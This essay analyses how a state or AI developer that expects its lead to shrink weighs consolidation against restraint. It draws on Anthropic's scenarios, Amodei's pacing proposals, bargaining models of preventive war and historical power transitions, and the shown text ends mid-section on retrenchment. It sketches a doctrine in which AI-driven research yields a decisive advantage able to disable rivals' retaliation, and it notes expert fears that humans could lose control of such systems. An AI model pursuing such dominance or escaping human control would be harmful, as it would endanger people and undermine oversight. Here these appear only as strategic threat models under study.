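# What a leading AI developer or state gains from consolidation or restraint when it expects its lead to shrink

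## A leader that expects to be caught: terms and choices

A state or company that is ahead of its rivals but expects them to catch up can use its advantage while it lasts, by striking a rival, cutting off its supplies or locking in favourable arrangements. Or it can limit itself now, in the hope that the same limits will bind whoever leads next. Great powers have faced this choice for centuries, and artificial intelligence has revived it. The United States leads China in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and a handful of American companies lead everyone else, but neither the country nor the companies can be sure of staying ahead. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how that competition may affect stability between states.

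Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028* in May 2026. The paper puts American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and describes two situations that might hold two years later. In one, the lead has grown to between 12 and 24 months. In the other, which Anthropic calls "neck-and-neck", Chinese models trail by only a few months, spread faster through China's economy and army, and sell widely abroad because they are cheap. Anthropic thinks American policy in 2026 will largely decide whether this second situation comes about. It wants Washington to tighten controls on chips, act against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply) and get other countries to build on American AI.

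Four months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, partly because "the lead" means several things.

### What can erode

An eroding lead is an advantage in power or capability that its holder expects to shrink or lose. At least four kinds of advantage fit that description:

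- relative power, meaning a state's military and economic weight against a particular rival
- technical capability, meaning what its best systems can do
- market position, meaning its hold on customers, revenue and suppliers
- the ability to set rules that others follow

Leads in model quality, adoption and rule-setting can change at different times. In Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario, American models are still slightly better, but the balance of power shifts towards China because China uses its nearly equal models more widely. A company could likewise stop having the best model but keep its customers for a while. A leading state may write rules early, while others still have reason to sign, and accept that the rules limit it as well. Scholars call this institutional binding.

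Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects to talk of a single AI lead. He asks which capabilities the leader is ahead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal edge in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also count. Anthropic only partly addresses this objection. It ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the competition and concedes that intelligence alone is not enough, but it does not work out how many months of model lead would make up for a deficit elsewhere.

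A leader may also be wrong to expect a decline. Anthropic's warning of parity depends on what policymakers do, and the same document reports that the gap in computing power seems to be widening. By one analysis it cites, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The two claims are compatible, since smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation let Chinese developers do more than their own chips would allow. Still, the fear rests on a judgement about future policy, and Anthropic sells models that compete with cheap Chinese ones. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, likens the company's views to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. A leader that strikes or slows down because of a mistaken forecast harms its own position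 for no benefit, and may also make an enemy.

### Eight choices

Consolidation means using an advantage to enlarge or prolong it, whether by force, by denying inputs to rivals or by entrenching oneself. Restraint means limiting how far one uses or increases an advantage, either alone or in exchange for limits on others. Most of a leader's options fall under one or the other.

| Choice | What it could mean in AI | Kind |
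|---|---|---|
| Attack or sabotage the rival | Bombing data centres, or disrupting training by cyberattack | Consolidation |
| Deny it inputs | Controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines | Consolidation |
| Run faster | More chips and researchers; AI that helps to build its successor | Consolidation, when the leader uses its lead to extend its lead |
| Entrench favourable rules | Standards and infrastructure that tie other countries to the leader's systems | Consolidation |
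| Accept rules that bind both | A treaty on how fast AI may improve | Restraint |
| Spend the lead on safety | Holding back a finished model for more testing | Restraint |
| Retrench (cut commitments and spending to match one's means) | Giving up the frontier for cheaper, specialised products | Restraint, usually to save money |
| Do nothing | Carrying on as before | Neither |

Running faster is hard to classify, because a follower does it too. It counts as consolidation when the leader uses its lead to extend that lead, for instance by developing its next model with one that nobody else has. It also goes naturally with denial. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, Amodei argued that export controls were not a way to avoid competing, since American companies would still have to build better models. But Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the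 Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, concludes more harshly that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well. Running faster to gain time may therefore leave the leader with less time.

A leading developer that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. In November the company announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. Restraint that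 rivals can't verify may still improve safety, but it gives them little reason to reciprocate.

Some measures are both restraint and consolidation. A measure is restraint if it stops the leader from doing something it would otherwise have done, and consolidation if it makes the gap last longer than it otherwise would. A treaty that holds both sides to the same rate of improvement can do both, because whoever is ahead when it starts stays ahead. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei has compared a speed limit on AI that improves itself with the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

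Amodei's pacing plan would slow American companies, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation so that Beijing cannot overtake them during the slowdown. He says coordinated pacing would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In the United States, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company currently winning. Neither remark shows that the worry about safety is insincere, but both suggest that a leader will get little credit for sacrifice from a rule that keeps it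 ahead.

A state wages preventive war to stop a future shift in power, and pre-emptive war to stop an attack it believes is imminent. Bombing a data centre because the rival might be stronger in two years would be preventive, while bombing it because the rival was about to use its AI in an attack would be pre-emptive. Governments tend to claim pre-emption, since most lawyers regard preventive war as illegal. Israeli officials, for example, called their June 2025 strikes on Iran pre-emptive, although the aim of stopping a nuclear programme fits prevention better. A shrinking lead by itself supplies only a preventive motive for using force, because the danger lies in what the rival may become.

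### Decisive strategic advantage

States and companies usually survive losing a lead. Losing a lead in AI could matter more because some people think the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold depends on the period, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a state with nuclear weapons can ruin a nuclear-armed rival but cannot rule it while the rival can still retaliate.

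*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes how a small AI lead is supposed to grow that large. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers. The side with the better systems then improves them faster, and its lead grows at an increasing rate. Next it uses those systems to develop cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, large swarms of drones, and defences against nuclear missiles. Eventually it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. It can then use force, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme, which would make its position permanent.

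Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine, and describe two groups of experts who reject part of it. One group expects the same rapid progress but thinks humans would lose control of the resulting systems, so the leader would not hold the advantage either. The other expects AI to replace much human work without enabling any state to prevail over all the others. Even on the dominance view, it is unclear who would end up in charge of the winning country, since whoever controlled the system could use it to seize power at home.

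This possibility changes the calculation in several ways. A state that loses an ordinary lead can try to regain it, or find allies. If losing means permanent subordination, even a modest probability of it weighs heavily, and the rival, reasoning the same way, has its own motive to act early. Promises suffer too, because nobody could punish a dominant state for breaking one. Without a decisive advantage at the end, much of this pressure goes, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most of what people can do.)

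A good deal of policy therefore rests on the unproven premise that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policymakers for assuming this and links the assumption to the export controls. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out to examine the possible routes to domination one at a time. This seems right, because each step on a route could fail and nobody has yet seen a whole route work. A developer or state can also want a bigger lead without accepting the premise. Anthropic rejects the image of a race with a finish line but expects a large lead to reinforce itself.

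### What the choice turns on

The choice between consolidation and restraint depends mostly on four facts. One is how much the leader's margin will shrink and how quickly. A leader whose margin shrinks slowly can adjust as it goes, by trading some influence for agreements or by cutting costs. If it expects to lose most of its margin within two years, it may have time for only one large decision, which it must base on a forecast.

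Much also depends on whether the leader could reverse the shift later, because waiting is attractive if it could. In the economic theory of real options, being able to postpone an investment is valuable, and more so when the technology is uncertain, because the investor can learn more before deciding. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines why the United States and China are speeding up regardless. (Preemption here has its economic sense of getting there first.) In its model, L is the payoff to the side that deploys AGI first and F is the payoff to the side that follows. A prudent country would ordinarily deploy only if L is greater than zero, but one that fears coming second will deploy if L is greater than F. Suppose L is −10, F is −50, and both sides get zero if neither deploys. Each side still prefers going first to coming second, so both go ahead, and both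 expect to lose by it. The result depends on how bad each side believes second place to be, and so partly on whether it expects the side that deploys first to gain a decisive advantage.

A bargain may also fail if nobody can enforce it after the balance of power changes, because the side that becomes stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it. This is known as the commitment problem, and it affects the leader as well as the follower. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not trample them even if it gained a decisive advantage. If adversaries are sure that the United States will gain such an advantage and want to use it, the paper rates a credible promise as difficult, though perhaps feasible with great effort and technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, reassurance might be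 enough to keep them from starting a preventive conflict.

The last fact is what a leader could lose by acting early. If the United States or China openly attacked the other, it could lose almost everything. States have gone to war before because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) casts doubt on either country doing so over AI, because policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Some strategists nevertheless want great powers to threaten attacks on each other's AI projects to enforce controls, a scheme known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Restraint could also put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic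 warned prospective investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

### How companies differ from states

A company cannot lawfully use force, so the option in the first row of the table is unavailable to it. Because companies are subject to a government, they can enforce contracts with each other in court, whereas no court can reliably compel the United States or China. A legislature can also impose the same limit on all the companies in its territory at once, so none of them has to fear slowing down alone. Karpf wants public regulation for a related reason: rules shape what the market rewards, and he does not trust the industry to police itself.

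The same law can also hinder restraint, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Infobae reports that Amodei's plan for coordination between companies would need an exemption from the American government. Companies also face pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, though sceptical, accepts the company's claim that it delayed some training, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Few governments face a comparable penalty for misdescribing their restraint. A company in decline can also sell itself to a larger one, which states rarely can, and its staff and models then continue under the new owner.

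The leading AI companies still have power of their own. In January 2026 Amodei named AI companies as a source of risk, ranking them just after authoritarian governments. His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), are that they control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use frontier models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

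## Why expected decline can make early force rational

The theory of early force is about states. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some way for two states to divide what they have that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why sensible governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that governments bluff and keep secrets, and so misjudge each other. But Fearon also shows that two governments can understand each other perfectly and still go to war when one's lead is eroding, because the state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to honor a deal. This is known as a commitment problem.

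### Fearon's model

Two states share a good worth 1 in every period, without end. It could be territory, or influence over a region. One state is rising and the other is declining. In each period the riser demands a share, and the decliner either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes the whole good from then on. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- p1, the riser's chance of winning a war now
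- p2, its higher chance of winning from the next period onwards
- d, the discount factor, meaning how much a payoff of 1 next period is worth today (between 0 and 1)
- c, what a war costs the decliner, which it pays once

A good worth 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − d) in total. If d is 0.9, that comes to 10. A decliner that fights now wins all of this with probability 1 − p1 and pays c, so it can expect

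(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c

If it waits, the riser will have better odds next period and will demand as much as it can without starting a war. That leaves the decliner with exactly what it could expect from fighting at that point, which is (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. The riser can try to make up for this by being generous today. But the most it can give up today is the whole of today's good, so a decliner that waits gets at most

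1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c]

Fighting now beats this whenever

d × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − d)²

Suppose d is 0.9, war lowers the decliner's payoff by 2, and the riser would win a war today with probability 0.45. The table compares two possible rises.

| | Riser's chance goes to 0.55 | Riser's chance goes to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Decliner's expected payoff from fighting now | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Its share in each period after the shift | 0.25 | 0.30 |
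| The most it can get by waiting | 3.25 | 3.70 |
| Left side of the inequality | 0.045 | 0 |
| Right side | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Result | War | Peace |

If the riser's chance of winning a war rises to 0.50, it can keep the peace by handing over 80% of the good today and taking 70% in every later period. If its chance rises to 0.55, even handing over the whole good today would not compensate the decliner enough to prevent war. The decliner's losses continue in every later period, but the riser can compensate it only now, while the riser is still weaker.

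### Why the riser's promise is worthless

Both states would gain from a lasting deal. Suppose war would also reduce the riser's payoff by 2, so that it could expect 2.5 from fighting now. If the states agreed that the riser would take 60% permanently, it would get 6 and the decliner would get 4, more than either could expect from war. The riser would gladly promise this, but in the next period it could raise its demand to 75%. The decliner would give in, because fighting would by then be worth no more to it than the remaining 25%. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee would mean nothing once the riser was dominant.

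This can happen even if the rising state is neither greedy nor dishonest. Fearon assumes that each state knows what the other wants and that these aims do not change. In his example, Russia before 1914 might have liked to promise Austria that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a somewhat bolder policy, and Austria would have had to accept it.

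In this account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, and may not fear attack at all. A convincing promise not to attack may therefore fail to reassure it, because the rising state has still not promised to moderate its demands. Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to fight today. But when the time comes it will prefer to give in, and the rising state knows this.

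The rising side could also give away some of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain too. In Fearon's interpretation, this reduced their reasons for attacking it.

The incentive to fight early also depends a good deal on who sets the terms after the shift. Fearon assumes that the riser does, and that it takes everything above the minimum that keeps the decliner from fighting. If the decliner still made the offers in the worked example, it could offer the riser 3.5, which is what the riser could expect from a war once its chance of winning had risen to 0.55. The decliner would keep 6.5, so it would have no reason to fight before the shift. A state that expects to keep control of the bargaining therefore has less to fear from a decline in its military odds.

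### Speed, size and the cost of war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several other kinds of conflict, including some coups and civil wars. In each case, a party that is weak now but will be strong later has to buy off one that is strong now. Let B be the total value of whatever they are dividing, M1 what the riser can secure by force and M2 what the decliner can. Bargaining is bound to fail at some point if

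d × M1(next period) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)]

Early force can be rational when the shift in power over one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could get by fighting. The declining party loses little in any one period of a slow shift, so the rising party can usually compensate it from the surplus. When the shift is large and sudden, the compensation needed is more than the rising party can credibly offer.

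The cost of war needs some care here. In Fearon's version the decliner pays it once, and Powell points out that such a cost becomes negligible when states are very patient. If d is 0.99 and c is still 2, a rise in the riser's chance from 0.45 to 0.46 is enough to cause war, which is hard to believe. Powell thinks it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the good permanently. Call that fraction w, and call the rise in the riser's chance of winning s. A very patient decliner then fights if

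s × (1 − w) > w

For early force to be rational, the rising side's chance of winning has to jump by more than 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, and by more than 33 points if war destroys a quarter. If war destroys half, no jump is large enough.

Colin Krainin, a political scientist, has argued that long-run shifts in power can cause preventive war even when no single step is large, and a variation on Powell's model shows how. Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the good, that d is 0.99, and that the riser's chance of winning climbs by three percentage points a year, from 0.40 to 0.70 over ten years. A single rise of three points would not cause war, because the riser could offset the decliner's loss with concessions. But the losses over the whole decade are too large to offset. A decliner that fights at the start can expect 54, while one that waits gets at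 most 43, even if the riser hands over the entire good in each of the ten years.

The model also applies to pre-emption, although the motive is different. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f. Powell observes that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts power against itself. If war destroys a tenth of the disputed good and both states are patient, no peaceful division will hold once f exceeds about 5.6 percentage points.

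Concessions can have a similar effect when what a state concedes is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell finds that bargaining can survive a series of concessions if each shifts the balance of power only slightly, but breaks down when one concession shifts it a lot, as handing over a mountain pass might. Conceding advanced chips could have the same effect in a bargain over AI, since the rival could use them to build better systems.

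### Growth and secret investment

Fearon and Powell mostly treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. This changes the prediction, because a leader that can see the investment perfectly can deter it by threatening to attack. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace without being carried out.

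In *Known Unknowns*, a hidden investment is more dangerous than a visible one because the rival may try to finish the work in secret and shift the balance of power before the leader can stop it. Knowing this, the leader may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming at all.

This seems to contradict Fearon, in whose model states fight even when nothing is hidden from them, but the cases differ in whether the rival can choose not to rise. Inspection can reassure a leader that a rival has not started a weapons programme. It is much less reassuring when the rival's economy is growing, because the leader already knows about the growth and the rival cannot reasonably agree to stay poor. A programme to build powerful AI would fall between these cases, since it is a deliberate investment that a government could partly conceal, but it also depends on a growing industry.

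Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that economic shifts large and rapid enough to fit the theory are exceedingly rare. If so, differences in national growth, which shift power slowly, seldom cause war this way unless they accumulate as Krainin describes. The theory applies best to new weapons, which can sharply increase a rival's power within a few years.

### Which decliners are likely to fight

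Levy prefers to treat prevention as a motive for war rather than a type of war, because a government usually has several reasons for fighting. For example, he argues that the preventive motive may have been necessary for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, but that other things were necessary too.

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy argues that the preventive motive grows with the size of the decline that leaders expect. It is strongest when they think the rival will overtake them and that they cannot prevent this by other means. They must also expect serious conflict with the rival later, since a state has little reason to attack a rising friend. Finally, they must think they can win now with bearable losses, and be willing to take a certain risk today to avoid an uncertain one later. These conditions help explain why the motive so often does not lead to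 war. According to Fearon, Levy thinks it is rarely enough to cause a war by itself. Fearon believes the same was probably true in 1914, when fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk a war that it still hoped to avoid.

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to start a major war (one that involves all the great powers and threatens their survival) is one that is militarily dominant but declining steeply. A rising state would do better to wait, because it will be stronger later. Decline looks worst to a state that has the strongest army but a smaller economy, population and resource base than its rival, because its leaders have little hope of recovering. Copeland adds that where there are several great powers, a declining state must be much stronger than each of the others before it will attack, since it may have to fight more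 than one of them. Where there are only two, it may attack even when it is merely equal to its rival.

His theory predicts who will start a major war better than it predicts whether there will be one. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". But *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) concludes that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. Both can be true, because declining states might start most great-power wars even if the majority of such states never start one.

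*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* attributes much of the difference to the kind of government. It argues that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. That claim depends heavily on which wars count as preventive. Israel was a democracy in 1956, and if Levy is right, it had a preventive motive, among others, for attacking Egypt. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 also makes the claim harder to defend today, because the United States justified that war largely by the weapons Iraq might acquire.

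Domestic politics can also push a government toward war. In one of Powell's models, winning a war makes a faction more likely to stay in power. The faction may therefore choose to fight even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, because its domestic rivals cannot promise to give it a fair share once they take over. A government that talks about national decline may be worried about losing power itself.

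### Four objections

Forecasts of decline are often wrong, and a government that acts on a false one fights for nothing. The model can allow for this. Suppose, in the first example, that the riser's chance may go from 0.45 to 0.55 but may also stay where it is. The decliner should then fight only if it is more than 72% sure of the rise, so doubt will prevent many wars over modest shifts. But if the feared rise would take the riser's chance to 0.80, being 21% sure is enough. A defender of early action can therefore reply that an uncertain forecast still justifies force when the possible loss is very large. That reply is valid within the model, but it should make people uneasy, because governments are probably worst at judging how likely unprecedented upheavals are.

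A war may also speed up the decline it was meant to stop. Much depends on Fearon's assumption that the winner keeps everything forever. If a victorious decliner in the first example enjoyed the whole good for only five periods and then had to settle for the quarter share it was trying to avoid, fighting would be worth about 1.1 to it instead of 3.5, far less than the 3.25 it could get by waiting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make the related criticism that the theory explains why fighting starts but does not properly explain how fighting solves the problem when both states survive.

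A common argument is that a war that weakens both sides can still help the one it weakens less, because power is relative. Peace can also be expensive if it depends on deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He feared that it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government", and wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to show that a state might attack to escape the cost of permanent armament, even if it expects deterrence to work. However, Eisenhower never attacked, and the argument holds only if victory would be decisive enough to let the winner disarm.

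Other states may defend a rising state that is attacked. If their help raises its present chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.50, a later rise to 0.55 no longer justifies a preventive war. But if they would help it just as much in a later conflict, its chance would go from 0.50 to 0.60, and war would be rational again. Allies therefore discourage a preventive attack mainly when they would fight an aggressor but would not back the rising state's demands in peacetime. Copeland argues that third parties count for less when there are only two great powers. This may be correct about the fighting itself, but a weaker country can still deny bases or trade to a state that attacks without provocation, which raises the attacker's costs.

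Nuclear weapons raise c, the cost of war, perhaps beyond anything the decliner could gain. In the first example, fighting would give it a share of the good worth 5.5 before costs, while accepting a generous offer today would give it 1. If war costs it more than 4.5, it should never fight, however steep its decline, because the most it can lose by giving in is the good itself. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro thinks that in a nuclear world the United States could keep its military superiority for a long time, provided it accommodates China's economic growth. On that view, a nuclear state can safely let a rival grow richer, because wealth alone does not enable the rival to conquer it.

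A state could get around this objection in three ways, all of them dangerous. It could attack before its rival has nuclear weapons. It could choose sabotage or a limited strike, which would reduce the expected damage to itself only if it were right that the rival would not escalate. Or it could come to believe that decline threatens its survival, so that giving in could lose it more than the good it was bargaining over. It might believe this if it expected to lose its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that thought a rival's AI would soon be able to disarm it could not count on its own arsenal to make decline tolerable, although the arsenals on both sides would still make attacking today extremely dangerous.

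## What declining great powers have done

Studies of how often war broke out when one great power caught up with another give very different results. The best-known list contains 16 cases from the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. Another study examines 18 cases since 1870 and finds that war broke out near the point of overtaking in one to four of them. The results depend heavily on which states count as great powers and what counts as an overtaking, and researchers disagree about both.

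### Which side attacks

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). A power transition occurs when a rising state approaches or overtakes the dominant state in power. Organski thought an even balance of power made war more likely, while many of his contemporaries believed it kept the peace. In his theory, the dominant state builds an international order that suits itself and its friends, and no one can challenge that order while the dominant state is far stronger than everyone else. War becomes likely when a state that dislikes the order grows nearly as strong as the dominant one, and it is this challenger that attacks. A rising state that is content with the order has no reason to attack.

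Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980). They took pairs of leading states over successive periods and asked whether the two were roughly equal in power, whether one was overtaking the other, and whether they fought a major war.

| Pair of leading states | Pairs at peace | Pairs at war |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly stronger | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
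| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

If the five warring pairs were spread among the twenty by chance, all five would land in the bottom row less than 2% of the time. But the pairs are not independent, because they come from at most four wars: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. In *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), Steve Chan questions whether the first two should be counted. Levy, reviewing the book in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), agrees, since none of the states in those wars wanted to challenge Britain or the global order. If those two wars supply two of the five pairs, removing those pairs raises the probability to about 7%.

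The table also leaves out dissatisfaction, although the theory depends on it. Later researchers have tried to measure it by how closely a state's alliances resemble the leader's, or by the state's borrowing costs, but Levy reports that every attempt has drawn substantial objections. Without a good measure, researchers may be tempted to call a rising state satisfied because it did not fight, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

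Preventive-war theory holds that the declining leader, rather than its challenger, has the motive to attack. Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a leading state pays more and more to defend its position while its share of the world's wealth falls. It can respond by raising more money or reducing its burdens. Gilpin thought the most attractive way to reduce them was to weaken the challenger by war while the leader still had the stronger army. He considered retreat hazardous because rivals might take it for weakness.

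Organski's version has trouble explaining when the challenger attacks. A challenger that attacks before it has caught up will probably lose, and Organski called such an attack foolish. In *The War Ledger*, he and Kugler concluded that challengers attack only after overtaking the leader, but more recent work in the same tradition finds that war is most likely shortly before that point. Levy considers the question unresolved and treats an attack by the challenger and a preventive war by the leader as two separate ways a transition can turn violent.

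The evidence on who starts these wars is thin. J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to DiCicco and colleagues' roundtable, cites a 2003 statistical study by Douglas Lemke as showing that, after a transition, dominant states are less likely than challengers to strike first, which counts against Gilpin's view. But in the Peloponnesian War, this literature's standard example, the established power, Sparta, began the fighting. Levy complains that both sides in the debate have paid far too little attention to who attacks and when.

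### Germany in 1914

The First World War can support either theory, depending on which country one compares with Germany. Germany was a rising challenger to Britain, as power-transition theory requires, but it also had a military lead over Russia that it expected to lose. Levy thinks the comparison with Russia matters more, because Germany saw Russia's growing power as its main threat and had largely given up its naval race with Britain by 1911–12.

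Copeland makes the strongest case that declining powers turn to preventive war. In *The Origins of Major War* he examines conflicts and crises from Sparta and Athens to the Cuban missile crisis, and 1914 is central to his argument. He believes German leaders were confident in their army but certain that Russia would outgrow Germany, and that they deliberately steered the July crisis towards a general war.

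Germany's leaders were undoubtedly afraid before the First World War. An essay in The American Interest attributes their fear to the growth of the Russian army, new railways that would soon let it mobilise much faster, and changes to France's conscription laws to put more men in the field. Germany's plans depended on being able to fight both countries at once, and it was losing that ability. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, expected a war that would ruin European civilisation for decades, but he pressed ahead anyway.

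It is less clear whether fear drove Germany's decisions. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, quotes the diary of a young aide to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. On the evening of 7 July 1914, the two men talked gloomily about Russia's rapid military growth and Austria's weakness. Bethmann had just promised Austria German support for strong measures after the assassination of its archduke. Zelikow concludes that the chancellor was not planning a preventive war at that point but was trying, without much thought, to prop up an ally. The diary is good evidence that Bethmann was pessimistic, but only weak evidence of what he intended to do. It fits Fearon's milder reading, that fear of Russia made Germany more willing to take risks, at least as well as Copeland's.

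An essay in The American Interest generalises from 1914 to other ambitious powers that rise, peak and begin to decline before they have got what they wanted, such as Germany in 1939 and Japan in 1941. The essay accepts that Hitler would have started a major war at some point, so decline can explain only his timing, because he had rearmed early and expected other countries to catch up. Japan attacked a country with far greater resources, which fits neither a theory of war between near-equals nor one in which the strongest army strikes. Its leaders thought that American shipbuilding would soon erase their naval advantage. The American embargo of 1941 gave them less time still by cutting off oil, which Japan needed, and Japan attacked before its supply ran out.

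All three examples are famous because they ended in war, so they cannot show how often a power that fears decline takes such a gamble. Estimating that would require a list that also includes the powers that feared decline and did not take one.

### Counting transitions

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) describes 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. War followed in 12 of them. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990. Allison calls the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power made war inevitable. Allison thinks the odds of avoiding war between the United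 States and China are poor, though he does not consider it inevitable.

Chan mainly objects that readers cannot tell how Allison chose the cases. For instance, the list omits the Opium War between Britain and China, although China still had the world's largest economy in the early nineteenth century and might reasonably count as a declining leader. The list also mixes contests for regional leadership with contests for world leadership, and the political scientist William Thompson notes that Allison does not separate the two when he calculates how often they end in war. Levy thinks Allison is also mistaken to present the First World War mainly as a struggle between Britain and Germany.

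If Allison had overlooked eight peaceful transitions, adding them would lower the rate of war from 75% to 50%. Peaceful transitions are easier to overlook than wars because historians write less about them.

Chan also rejects the broader theory. He argues that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war between great powers, and that the declining leader may be the state that wants to overturn the existing order. Levy accepts the first point but notes that a factor can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still make war much more likely. Chan also worries that talk of a trap will lead governments to see war as inevitable and only prepare for it. Yuan-kang Wang, who reviewed the book alongside Levy, replies that the same talk might make leaders more careful.

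Lebow and Valentino (2009) find in *Lost in transition* that power transitions are very rare, that most have been peaceful, and that they seldom come from one economy growing faster than another. More often, the transition follows a war. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, owed much of their dominance after 1945 to a war that had ruined or exhausted the other great powers. If that is the usual order, then when a table shows wars and transitions close together, the wars may have caused the transitions rather than the reverse. Lebow and Valentino also find that war rarely resolves the conflicts of interest that a transition creates, which suggests that a declining leader is unlikely to solve its problem by force.

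In his later book *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses data on wars since 1648 to argue that great and rising powers have usually fought over their standing, and only rarely over security or material interests. A leader with that motive might fight over a humiliation that took away little of its real power, yet accept a large loss of power if its rival let it keep its dignity. The bargaining models of war leave out this motive because they measure everything in shares of a good.

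### Retrenchment

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent tested the common belief that declining states rarely retrench, or cut their commitments and spending, and that retrenchment fails when they do. They ranked the great powers by share of economic output and counted a state as in "acute relative decline" if it fell in the ranking and the change lasted at least five years. They found 18 cases since 1870.

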